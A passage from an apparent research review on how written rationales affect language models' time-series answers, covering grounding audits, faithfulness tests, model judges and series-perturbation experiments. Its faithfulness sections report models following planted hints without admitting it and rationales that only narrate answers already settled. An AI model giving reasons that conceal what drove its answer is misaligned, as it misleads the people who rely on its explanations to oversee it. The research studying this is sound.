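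Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was most accurate when its rationales were about 1,400 tokens long, and less accurate when they were shorter or longer, across about 5,000 answers. In the short rationales, the model often summarized each list of plays superficially and jumped to a conclusion. Rationales over 3,000 tokens contained an average of 14.1 self-corrections, typically beginning with "Wait", compared with 7.4 in those of 1,200 to 1,500 tokens.

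These findings are compatible because the two groups compared different things. Wang and colleagues compared several attempts at the same series, so the short and long rationales dealt with equally hard problems. Tan and colleagues compared answers to different questions. A hard question is likely to produce both a long rationale and a wrong answer, even if the extra length does no harm. In that case, cutting off long rationales would save tokens without improving the answers. To find out whether length itself matters, researchers would have to vary it deliberately while keeping the questions the same.

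When Tan and colleagues trained the small model with rewards for correct answers, its rationales became shorter as its accuracy rose.

### One rationale behind many forecasts

A forecast should also show how uncertain it is. One way to measure this is to have a model generate many possible futures and see how widely they vary. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, Biggs and Willis (2026) generated 80 forecasts per task with Qwen-3.6-27B, which first reasoned about the series. When asked to continue a record of monthly rainfall in San Diego from only two values, the model produced nearly the same seasonal pattern every time, and adding a third value made little difference.

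The way they used the reasoning probably contributed to this. To save time, the model reasoned only once for each run of a task, and all 80 futures followed from the same text. The variance of a forecast y across different rationales R has two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | R)] + Var(E[y | R])

The overall spread of forecasts combines the average spread within a single rationale and the spread that arises because rationales differ, for example on whether a recent rise is temporary. Using only one rationale leaves out the second part, so the overall spread will usually be too narrow even if the first part is right.

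But reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Biggs and Willis also had the model predict each point separately after the same kind of reasoning, and these predictions were much more spread out. On measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the average error was 0.84 for the separate predictions and 1.91 for the complete futures, which were also badly overconfident. In a complete future, the model writes each value after reading its own earlier ones, so it tends to continue whatever pattern it has started. This helped on a task where the text described the series as straight lines with a sudden change. There, the average error was 0.02 for the complete futures and 0.29 for the separate predictions. Since the model reasoned first in all of these tests, they don't show how varied its forecasts would have been without reasoning.

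### Why the results conflict

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Sleep staging, where writing out steps hurt all four of Chen and colleagues' models, requires one judgment about a whole recording, much like the questions TimeOmni-o1 answered better without reasoning. Counting drops or matching plays to changes in a team's chances of winning has natural intermediate steps. Heart diagnosis does too, but ChatTS-7B still did much worse on it when it wrote them out.

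Task type can't fully explain the difference, because the two studies share some data sources. Chen and colleagues took their sleep and activity data from OpenTSLM, which also supplied much of the medical data for TimeOmni-o1. Written steps hurt most of Chen and colleagues' models on these data but improved TimeOmni-o1's overall physiology score. That score combines several tasks, so it could have risen even if sleep staging got worse. Still, TimeOmni-o1 also learned from OpenTSLM's rationales, which were written with the answer in view, so its improvement makes it unlikely that such rationales always do harm.

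Model size doesn't fully explain the difference either. TimeOmni-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are larger than any model Chen and colleagues trained, and very small models may be unable to learn from complex rationales. But within their study, performance fell the most for the largest model, ChatTS-7B.

Differences in training are a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues' models learned to write rationales only by imitation. TimeOmni-o1 also went through reinforcement learning for question answering, with a reward for correct answers. That reward could weed out rationales that sound right but don't lead to the correct answer. Tan and colleagues' small model improved in a similar way.

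When training TimeOmni-o1 to forecast, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference rationales with the model's own in up to 30 percent of batches. This gave the model practice with the kind of flawed text it would have to use later, which a model trained only on reference rationales does not see until testing.

The models also differ in whether they can go back to the numbers. DeepSeek-R1 has the digits in its prompt and can copy an exact value at any point, which an encoder model can't do. In TimeOmni-o1, the forecasting component receives both the series and the language model's reasoning, so it still has the data even if a poor description makes its forecast worse. The verbalization bottleneck may therefore be a problem mainly for encoder models that produce their final answer as text.

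These explanations are conjectures, because the studies differ in several of these respects at once. A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same series with four kinds of material: answers alone, rationales from a writer that saw the answer, rationales from a writer that didn't see the answer but got it right, and descriptions computed from the signal. Repeating the experiment with and without a later stage of training that rewards correct answers would show whether that stage repairs the damage that bad rationales do.

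## Whether the written reasons are true, valid and faithful

Many people want written steps as an explanation, whether or not the steps improve the answer. An engineer who has to approve a shutdown needs to know why a model recommends one, and the explanation helps only if the reasons are correct. If the engineer also wants to predict the model's next recommendation, the reasons must be the ones that actually led to the answer.

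### Five properties of a rationale

Suppose a freezer logs these temperatures, in degrees Celsius, over eight hours:

−18, −18, −17, −12, −9, −13, −17, −18

The rule is to discard the contents if any reading is above −10. A sound rationale would be "The highest reading was −9, in hour 5. That is above −10, so discard the contents," followed by the final answer "discard." The table defines five properties of a rationale and, for each one, gives an invented case that lacks only that property.

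| Property | Meaning | A case that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The numbers support what the rationale says about them. | "The highest reading was −6, in hour 5. That is above −10, so discard the contents." Answer: discard. |
| Inference validity | The conclusion follows from the stated premises, true or not. | "The highest reading was −9, in hour 5. The limit is −10, so the freezer stayed cold enough. Keep the contents." Answer: keep. |
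| Conclusion consistency | The final answer agrees with the rationale's conclusion. | The sound rationale, followed by the answer "keep." |
| Plausibility | A reader finds the reasons convincing. | "Adding 10 to each reading gives −8, −8, −7, −2, 1, −3, −7, −8. One result is positive, so discard the contents." Answer: discard. |
| Faithfulness | The stated reasons are those that determined the answer. | The sound rationale and answer, word for word, from a model that answers "discard" whenever the prompt mentions a power cut. |

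As with the server log, a reader can find the misread temperature, the invalid inference and the mismatched answer by checking the numbers or rereading the text. The rationale that adds 10 to every reading is correct, but a reader may distrust it because it applies the rule in such an odd way.

A reader cannot detect the unfaithful rationale from the text alone, because its statements are true, its inference is valid and its answer is right. But the model based its answer on the power cut, so it will recommend discarding the contents again after the next one, even if the freezer stays at a steady −18 °C. Detecting this requires an experiment, such as removing the power cut from the prompt to see whether the answer changes.

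### An audit of two time-series systems

Chen, Ni and colleagues audited the written reasoning of TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL in their October 2026 study, which also tested how answers respond to changes in the series. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, as the judge. It split each rationale into separate claims about the series and labeled each one as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, without seeing the correct answers.

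| Percentage that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims: grounding | 49.4 | 50.1 |
| Whole outputs: grounding | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| Whole outputs: inference validity | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| Whole outputs: conclusion consistency | 64.0 | 92.2 |

About half of the claims were grounded. The other half includes claims the judge couldn't verify, so the share that contradicts the data is probably smaller.

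Accuracy did not reliably indicate whether claims were grounded. TimeOmni-VL's claims were grounded least often on the anomaly detection task, yet it correctly classified 70.9 percent of those series as normal or abnormal, more than the other three systems in the study.

The figures for whole outputs are much lower because a rationale passes only if its stated premises hold up, so one bad claim can fail it. If each claim had an independent 50 percent chance of being grounded, a rationale with three claims would pass 12.5 percent of the time, and one with six claims only 1.6 percent. On that assumption, TimeOmni-1's pass rate corresponds to between five and six claims per rationale, and TimeOmni-VL's to about three. The true claim counts are probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the same rationales. TimeOmni-VL may therefore have done better on whole outputs because it made fewer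 claims, not because it read the series more accurately.

The strict criterion also treats errors that don't affect the conclusion the same as errors that do. In the freezer example, reporting −6 instead of −9 would fail the whole rationale, although it doesn't affect the decision. So we can't conclude that only 2.1 percent of TimeOmni-1's rationales were good enough to act on. A rate that counted only errors in the claims on which the conclusion depends would be more useful for making decisions.

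Reasoning can also be invalid when the values it uses are correct. TimeOmni-1 had the relevant values right but treated a range of about 7.29 as larger than one of 14. Its final answer matched that mistaken conclusion, so checking the values or comparing the answer with the reasoning would not have revealed the error.

Of TimeOmni-VL's outputs, 92.2 percent passed the consistency check but only 34.3 percent passed the validity check. At least 57.9 percent therefore had a final answer that agreed with the rationale but reasoning that failed the validity check.

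TimeOmni-1 had more trouble with consistency. In the misplaced-peak case, the question asked for the approximate height of a series' recurring peaks. The rationale gave the correct height, "about 3.0," but the final answer was "less than 1.0."

To check the judge, a person labeled 240 claims and 100 whole outputs without seeing the judge's labels, the correct answers or the names of the systems. The person and the judge agreed on 96 percent of the claims. For whole outputs, they agreed on 98 percent of the grounding labels, 94 percent of the consistency labels and 89 percent of the validity labels. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was between 0.84 and 0.97.

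This is strong agreement, but judging errors could still distort the smallest figures and the smallest differences. A judge that wrongly passed 2 percent of ungrounded rationales would produce a rate like TimeOmni-1's even if none of that system's rationales were grounded. On validity, the 11 percent disagreement is larger than the seven-point gap between the two systems, so that gap may not be real. Only one person annotated the rationales, so we also don't know how often two people would agree about validity. These limits don't change the main finding that most rationales from these two small systems contained unsupported claims and invalid steps.

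### True reasons that did not produce the answer

The audit didn't test faithfulness. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give a very simple example of why a correct rationale doesn't settle it. They trained small models to write chains such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. A model could produce the same text whether it used the middle step to reach 96 or worked out the answer from the original expression and wrote the middle step only because training taught it to.

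A researcher can tell the two apart by changing the 18 to 30. The answer will change to 11 if the model uses the written step and stay at 96 if it doesn't. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

Wang and colleagues found that models learned to use their written steps when few of the training examples contained a wrong middle step, but learned to bypass them above a certain error rate. Developers often train time-series models on rationales of doubtful accuracy, which might teach those models to bypass their own descriptions too. This is only a conjecture, since Wang and colleagues studied three-layer models doing arithmetic.

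No one can directly observe which reasons determined a large model's answer, so some researchers look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 rationales from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. The experts judged 23 percent of the rationales for correct answers to be unfaithful, and 52 percent of those for wrong answers. A correct answer is therefore only modest evidence that the stated reasons produced it. This method also can't detect a case like the power cut, where the text is flawless.

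### Truncating, corrupting and paraphrasing the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that cut a model's rationale short, add mistakes to it or paraphrase it, and ran them on versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the model gives the same answer after losing most of its rationale, it probably didn't need the missing steps. If it gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into a step, it may not be using that step. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the steps or on their exact wording. The answers depended on the rationale much more in some tasks than in others.

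In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined what this variation depends on. They took rationales that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from the corrupted step. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning problems. On school mathematics, the model usually continued as if the mistake weren't there.

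Jia and Mu attribute the pattern almost entirely to difficulty. When the corruption was a changed number, the rate rose from 3.9 percent on school mathematics to 64.5 percent on difficult arithmetic. But the kind of corruption seems to matter too. On the computational problems in the harder set, which include that arithmetic, false statements in words led to wrong answers at most 24.2 percent of the time. Rationales about time series are full of numbers, so the result for changed numbers is probably more relevant.

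A model that ignores a planted mistake isn't necessarily unfaithful, since it may have noticed the mistake and silently recalculated. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) try to separate these cases by inserting a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning. To count as faithful, the model must keep the same position from its reasoning to its answer, unless it explains what it is rejecting. The inserted argument must also change the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

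By this standard, 49.7 percent of outputs from 12 open reasoning models were unfaithful. Most of these outputs failed because the model's position shifted without explanation, which is closer to a failure of conclusion consistency than to a hidden reason. The second requirement also seems too strict, because a model that openly rejects the flawed argument and keeps its original answer would fail it. The 49.7 percent figure therefore does not estimate how often models conceal what determined their answers. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness once they accounted for the model and the type of task. Adding reinforcement learning could make a model less faithful without making it less accurate.

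Other studies look for when a model settles on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked internal signals in nine open models and found that the models had often settled on an answer before their text reached it, so the remaining steps only narrated a decision already made. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps near the end of a rationale had little influence on the answer, and sometimes worked against it. On school mathematics, the useful influence ended at about the fifth step of six.

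### Planting a hint

Another test adds a cue that may sway the model's answer and checks whether its written reasons mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a suggested answer, or a pattern in the order of the options, and then justify their choice on other grounds. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

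Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each question appeared once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favored that answer, and in another, the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

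These rates depend heavily on what counts as an admission. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of model judges, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning and 97.3 percent under the second method. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model claims to have reached the same view independently, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

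The wording of the hints also matters. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 2025 figure, and suggests that his more explicit hints were one reason. Neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

Where a model admits to using the hint can matter more to users than how often it does so. In a simple keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87 percent of the models' reasoning but only 29 percent of their final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent, so someone who saw only its final responses would not learn that the hint had played a part.

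A model whose written reasons always mention the hints it used could still be unfaithful in other ways. The test covers one known influence at a time, and testers might not think to include an influence such as the power cut in the freezer example.

### Which tests researchers have applied to time series

Researchers seem to have applied only one of these tests, truncation, to a time-series model, in the *Lapras* experiment with SLIP-1B. Chen, Wu and colleagues didn't report how often the answer stayed the same when the later sentences were missing, which would have been more informative about faithfulness.

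No one appears to have published a test that corrupts or paraphrases the steps of a time-series rationale, or that plants a hint and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Such tests would be easy to run. In the earlier software-update example, a researcher could take a correct rationale, move the low from minute 10 to minute 13, which is after the update, and let the model continue. If the model now recommends undoing the update, it is relying on its written description. If it still recommends keeping the update, it either did not use the description or went back to the numbers. To plant a hint, the researcher could add to the prompt that the head of operations blames the update.

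Results from other fields are a weak guide to what such tests would find. If Jia and Mu are right about difficulty, models should rely on their written steps most when a series is hard to interpret, which is also when those steps are most likely to be wrong.

### Model judges and their accuracy

People can't check thousands of rationales by hand, so researchers increasingly use model judges. *TSQueryBench* tests how well these judges work for time series. For each of 500 synthetic series, Sivalingam and colleagues used a program to write a correct explanation, a partly correct one with each number changed by up to 15 percent, and a wrong one. In the ranking test, a model received all three and picked the best. In the scoring test, it received one at a time and labeled each one correct, partly correct or wrong. Random guessing would score 33 percent on both tests.

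| Accuracy (percent) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek v3.2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 49 | 56 | 74 | 41 | 67 | 84 |
| Scoring | 29 | 47 | 56 | 35 | 67 | 72 |

Sivalingam and colleagues' results give only partial support, and only for some models, to their conclusion that language models can be reliable judges of time-series explanations, particularly for trends and other patterns. In the scoring test, the models assessed one explanation at a time, as judges usually have to. Claude 3 Haiku's result was consistent with guessing, Llama did worse than guessing, and even Qwen, the best of the six, was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

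The ranking results look better, but the wrong explanations may have been too easy to spot. The program wrote them in long, hedged language, and some contradicted themselves. One stated that a series had no significant anomaly and then described a deviation of about 350 percent. A judge could reject such an explanation without looking at the series and score 50 percent by guessing between the other two. Llama and Claude 3 Haiku scored lower than that, and Gemma 3 only slightly higher. Asking the models to rank the explanations without the series would show how much they relied on style.

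Sivalingam and colleagues also argue that models are consistently better at judging explanations than at writing them, but their own results include clear exceptions. Gemma 4 correctly explained 98 percent of single spikes but picked the correct explanation only half the time, and DeepSeek's figures were 94 and 54 percent. The comparison also favors judging, because a model that guesses can get a third of the rankings right but will almost never write a correct explanation by chance. On changes in volatility, where the models wrote almost no correct explanations, their ranking accuracy ranged from 36 to 62 percent. With only 50 series, guessing could easily produce a score of 36 percent.

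The partly correct explanations were sometimes very close to the correct ones. For the series in which Qwen misplaced the change in volatility, the correct version gave standard deviations of 7.17 and 3.25, and the partly correct one gave 7.0 and 3.7. To be sure which was right, a model would have to calculate the standard deviations of dozens of values without a calculator.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 96 percent agreement with a human in the rationale audit suggests that a newer model with a narrower task can do much better. It judged one claim at a time, and its instructions defined each label. However, the audit measured agreement with one person, whereas the other study used labels that were correct by construction. Anyone who uses a model judge should still measure its accuracy on the kind of claim it will assess, because the results for one judge are a poor guide to another's accuracy.

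### Checks by program

A short program can check many numerical claims more reliably than any model judge. It can find the highest freezer reading and its hour, or confirm that 14 is larger than 7.29, and it will return the same result every time. Chen, Ni and colleagues used exact calculation to find the correct answers to some of their questions after altering the series.

A program could check the answers to only about 134 of the 517 questions that compared series, because the other answers couldn't be determined exactly. A program needs a formula for every claim, and phrases such as "sharp drop" or "unusually volatile" don't have one. Someone, often a language model, also has to translate each sentence into a calculation. If the translation is wrong, the program will check the wrong claim.

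Model judges and programs can be combined. The instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol allowed it to use derived measurements, such as trend and autocorrelation (how strongly values depend on earlier ones), but told it not to treat them as decisive when a claim was ambiguous. Neither method can establish from the series alone why electricity demand rose or what a share price will do next.

### Grading against a reference rationale

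In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) grade such explanations by comparing them with a reference. Their benchmark covers ten data sets, including solar power, taxi trips and share prices. To create the references, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write several rationales for each series and turn each one into a forecast. A verifier, also based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored the results from 1 to 5.

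A rationale could become a reference only if it scored at least 4 and its forecast had a lower error than a baseline that repeats the last cycle. This ruled out 84 percent of the candidates. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each tested model's rationale with the reference and gives it separate scores from 1 to 5 for its use of domain knowledge, its description of trend and seasonality, the relevance of any events it mentions, and whether the forecast follows from it.

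This method can grade statements that a program can't check, but a successful forecast doesn't make the reasons behind it true. A share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the rationale. Some candidates will also succeed by luck, because the system tries several at a time for up to three rounds. On solar power, the success rate rose from 39 percent with one round to 88 percent with six. Ahamed and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback between rounds corrects the reasoning, but the increase alone doesn't show that. Six independent attempts with a 39 percent chance each would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time, although plain retries would do less well in practice because some series are harder than others.

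Other evidence for the references is partly circular. The verifier receives the forecast's error, and its instructions link high scores to low errors, so a correlation between the two is expected. The final judge grades the reasoning with access to the values that the tested model had to predict, and therefore to which forecasts were accurate. This weakens the finding that better reasoning goes with better forecasts.

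The references were also written with hindsight. One predicts a sharp fall in solar output because of a tornado outbreak on April 7 and 8, 2006, which fell within the forecast period. The tested models had no information about that period. This seems to matter less than one might expect, since the models' average reasoning score rose only from 3.08 to 3.11 when the researchers gave them the future events for 100 cases.

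Three experts reviewed 20 samples, and their ratings correlated at 0.70 with the verifier's scores. With so few samples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and this check didn't cover the final judge. The experts rated the references 4.07 for logic on average and the rejected rationales 3.78, so the rejected ones seemed almost as logical. In a separate comparison, the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 correlated at 0.84, so the grading doesn't depend much on which judge is used, but any error in the reference would affect both judges' scores.

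Gemini 3 Pro's scores resemble the results of the rationale audit. On sales of car parts, it averaged 4.95 for making its forecast follow from its rationale but 2.90 for describing the trend and seasonality correctly. On Amazon's share price, the figures were 3.98 and 1.83. When it reasoned before forecasting, its error fell from 1.04 to 0.83 on solar power but rose from 0.72 to 1.11 on Amazon's share price. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias," in which a model invents a causal story and bases its forecast on it.

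The grading also has a weakness with share prices. If a price behaves much like a random walk, an honest rationale would be that the next week's movements are largely unpredictable. Yet 328 of the 512 Amazon samples have a reference that explains where the price should go, and that reference was chosen because its forecast happened to turn out well. A model that declined to invent a similar explanation could lose points.

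## Whether the answer depends on the series

As the freezer example showed, a model can give the right answer without using the series. Researchers can test for this by changing or removing the numbers while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### Right answers without the numbers

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent thousands of scenarios, such as a coffee shop's sales over a day, and write code to produce a matching series for each. GPT-4 then wrote multiple-choice questions about what would happen if something in the scenario changed. The models answered each question twice, once with the series and once with only the question and basic details such as units and dates.

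| Correct answers, without / with the series (percent) | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one series | 83 / 83 | 90 / 88 | 93 / 92 | not tested |
| Questions about two series | 26 / 26 | 30 / 27 | 51 / 53 | 67 |
| Two series, with a near-copy of the right answer | 26 / 26 | 26 / 28 | 28 / 28 | 62 |

On questions about one series, seeing the numbers did not improve the answers. The wording of the question and general knowledge were enough to answer equally well, since a person can guess a good deal about a coffee shop's day without seeing its sales.

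In a harder test, Merrill and colleagues asked about the differences between two series. They discarded almost half of the questions because GPT-3.5 could answer them without seeing either series. On the remaining questions, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 got about half right, but again it did almost as well without the series.

GPT-4 had written these questions, so it may have recognized the kind of answer it tends to write. To check this, the researchers added a wrong option to each of 144 questions, copying the right answer but changing its numbers. A model that chose by style would then have to guess between the two, and its score should fall by about half. GPT-4's score fell from 53 to 28 percent. People, who saw the series as plots, scored only slightly lower, so the series did contain the information needed.

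These models are now old, but the problem lies partly in the questions, and newer models can exploit weak questions too. Better questions are possible. In *QuAnTS* (2025), a set of questions about recorded movements, a language model given only the question or only the series did about as well as guessing.

### Six ways to alter a series

In the October 2026 study that also audited rationales, Chen, Ni and colleagues made six different changes to each series. They collected 2,600 questions from public benchmarks into a test called COMMON-TSQA and gave them to TimeOmni-1, ChatTS, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL. The question, the answer options and the background text stayed the same throughout. This table shows what each change would do to the server log from the start of the report:

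| Change | The server log becomes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 44, 42, 71, 41, 43, 40, 42, 44, 41, 43 | The values, but not their order |
| Flatten | 45, 45, 45 and so on | The average level |
| Noise | Random draws with the same mean and standard deviation, such as 52, 38, 47, 44, 61 | The approximate level and spread |
| Swap | The log from another question in the same dataset | A realistic series, but the wrong one |
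| Remove | A note that the series has been omitted | Only the text |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 and so on | The length |

Comparing how different changes to the series affect a model's performance can show what information the model uses. For example, if it does as well with shuffled values as with the original series, it isn't getting anything useful from their order.

### What happened without the series

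The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after Chen and colleagues removed the series. It leaves out forecasting, which needs a different measure.

| Task, with → without the series | TimeOmni-1 | ChatTS | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 61 → 46 | 62 → 54 | 65 → 46 | 71 → 46 |
| Pattern recognition | 61 → 53 | 60 → 59 | 55 → 44 | 58 → 59 |
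| Comparing series | 59 → 51 | 55 → 46 | 47 → 35 | 53 → 36 |
| Diagnosing causes | 34 → 28 | 28 → 31 | 27 → 19 | 33 → 30 |
| Choosing an action | 43 → 21 | 26 → 26 | 26 → 22 | 50 → 27 |

The anomaly scores without the series look reasonable only because the task has two possible answers. Without the series, ChatTS always answered "anomalous" and the other three systems always answered "normal". Since 54 percent of the 285 series had an anomaly, always answering "anomalous" scores 54 percent. With the series, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL beat that by only 6 and 16 points.

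On pattern recognition, the series affected many of ChatTS's answers without making them more accurate overall. Accuracy was 59.91 percent with the series and 59.23 percent without it, which alone might suggest that ChatTS ignored the numbers, but removing the series changed 30.5 percent of its answers. In about 14 of every 100 questions a right answer became wrong, and in about 13 a wrong answer became right. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

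Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the content of the series. Language models sometimes change their answers after a trivial edit to the prompt, and removing a series is a large edit. To estimate this effect, researchers could count how many answers change when, for example, they reword the instructions without changing the numbers.

The other changes show that ChatTS did respond to the numbers, since its accuracy on pattern recognition fell to 24 percent with flattened series. But with a series from another question, it scored 59.07 percent, almost the same as with the right one. The substitutes came from the same dataset and subject area, so some of them probably had the same correct answer. Even so, much of ChatTS's score seems to come from the questions and options. For instance, a model can tell from a question about the height of a series' "recurring peaks" that the series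 has them.

TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL clearly used the series when choosing an action, since both scored 22 points lower without it. ChatTS scored no lower without the series, but its score had little room to fall, because 26 percent is about what guessing among four options would give.

A system that relies on the series should also detect when it is missing. *ECG-LLM* (2026) describes a model for heart recordings that, when given no recording, requested one instead of making a diagnosis. When the researchers supplied random noise, its output stopped making clinical sense. They report this as a qualitative check, without error rates. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) gives a contrary example, in which a model given the plot but not the numbers wrote that an index had reached 90.5 in 2009 and 105 in 2014. Neither value appears in the plot.

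### Why flattening improved some forecasts

For forecasts, Chen and colleagues used the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average size of the forecast errors by a measure of how much the series normally moves. In its basic form, that measure is the average change from one past value to the next:

MASE = mean |actual − forecast| / mean |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|

The division makes it possible to average errors over series with different units. Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means the forecast was off by as much as the series typically moves in one step.

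TimeOmni-1's forecast error (MASE) fell from 1.739 with the original series to 1.321 with flattened ones. The error also fell for Time-MQA, from 2.258 to 2.106, and very slightly for TimeOmni-VL, from 2.650 to 2.604. ChatTS produced no forecasts that the researchers could score. A flattened series contains no trend, cycle or recent movement, so better forecasts from it can't come from a better understanding of how the series behaves.

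This can happen with the server log, where the average step is 8.3. Suppose the next three readings are 43, 41 and 44, and a model given the log with the spike forecasts another spike, predicting 43, 71 and 42. Its average error is 10.7, which gives a MASE of 1.28. A model given only a row of 45s has less information about the server, but it will probably predict 45 three times, which gives an average error of 2.3 and a MASE of 0.28.

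Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in the forecasts. Flattening moved nearly all of them closer to the average of the original series. This usually reduced the error for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA but more often increased it for TimeOmni-VL, so a few large improvements probably account for TimeOmni-VL's slightly better average error.

Time-MQA seems to have gained almost nothing from the order of the values, since its error was 2.260 when random noise replaced the series, practically the same as with the real data. TimeOmni-1 did gain something from the order, since shuffling the values raised its error from 1.739 to 1.929, but it would still have done better by ignoring every rise and fall. All three systems depended on the level of the series, and their errors were between 17 and 39 when they were given no series or one from another question.

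### When the change alters the right answer

Changing a series can change the right answer, so an answer marked wrong after the change is not always a failure to cope with it. If a question asks which of two series has the larger range, for example, flattening both makes both ranges zero, and the right answer becomes a tie. A model that answers "tie" has read the new numbers correctly, but researchers who grade it against the original answer will mark it wrong.

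Chen and colleagues therefore recalculated the right answers for the 134 comparison questions that a program could check. If the right answer had changed, they called a response that matched the new one a correct update and a response that matched the original one a stale answer. This table covers every change except removal, which leaves nothing to calculate from:

| Percent | TimeOmni-1 | ChatTS | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
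|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the original answers | 42 | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| Accuracy against the recalculated answers | 73 | 68 | 49 | 74 |
| Where the right answer changed: correct updates | 79 | 83 | 51 | 78 |
| Where the right answer changed: stale answers | 15 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

All four systems seem to do badly on altered series when graded against the original answers, but three of them get about 70 percent right against the recalculated answers.

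These figures are high in large part because many cases were easy. The right answer changed in 327 combinations of question and change, and 233 of those involved flattened or zeroed series. Two constant series are easy to recognize, and many comparisons between them end in a tie. Swapped series are a better test because the model has to compare realistic numbers. With swapped series, correct updates fell to 45–67 percent and stale answers rose to 16–27 percent. Guessing among the three possible answers (larger, smaller or equal) would produce about a third correct updates and a third stale answers, so the systems did use the new numbers, though far from reliably.

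The choice of answer key can reverse a conclusion about training. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared Time-MQA with the general language model it was built from. Under the original answers, Time-MQA's special training seemed harmful, lowering accuracy on altered series from 40 to 25 percent. Under the recalculated answers, it raised accuracy from 27 to 38 percent. Most of this improvement came from flattened and zeroed series. On swapped series, correct updates rose only from 28 to 30 percent, so the training seems to have taught the model to recognize constant series more than to compare real ones.

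The researchers could recalculate answers only for these comparisons, so the problem remains for the other tasks. Some of the responses behind ChatTS's fall to 24 percent on flattened patterns, for example, must have been sensible, because a flat line no longer has the pattern listed in the answer key.

### Missing and incorrect timestamps

A series often comes with dates or times, which link its values to events in the world. To test whether models use them, Huang, Yao and colleagues altered the times in 310 questions from two *TSRBench* tasks (*Put the World Back*, November 2026).

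In 150 basketball questions, the model sees an ordered list of plays with one missing, and a table of the score and each team's chance of winning. The table marks the row where the play is missing, and the model picks the play from four options. In 160 news questions, the model sees six to eight summaries of news events and a series that scores events from −10 for conflict to +10 for cooperation. It also gets the times of the events in random order, without being told which time belongs to which event. It chooses which of four possible orders the events happened in.

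Huang and colleagues replaced the times of events with offsets such as "1.7 seconds before," removed the times, or gave events the wrong times. They tested models including GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| Correct answers (percent) | True times | Offsets | No times | Wrong times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.3 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
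| Basketball, Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 88.7 |
| News, GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.9 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 31.9 |
| News, Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 55.0 | 43.1 | 59.4 |

In basketball, the two models hardly needed the times, because the plays were already in order and the marked row showed where to look. According to another language model that reviewed GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning, GLM-5.3-Flash usually chose its answer from the change in score at that row. For example, if one team gained three points, the missing play was a three-point shot. This method uses the numbers but doesn't require matching plays to the table by time. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, relied on the times more, and its accuracy fell from 68 to 51 percent without them.

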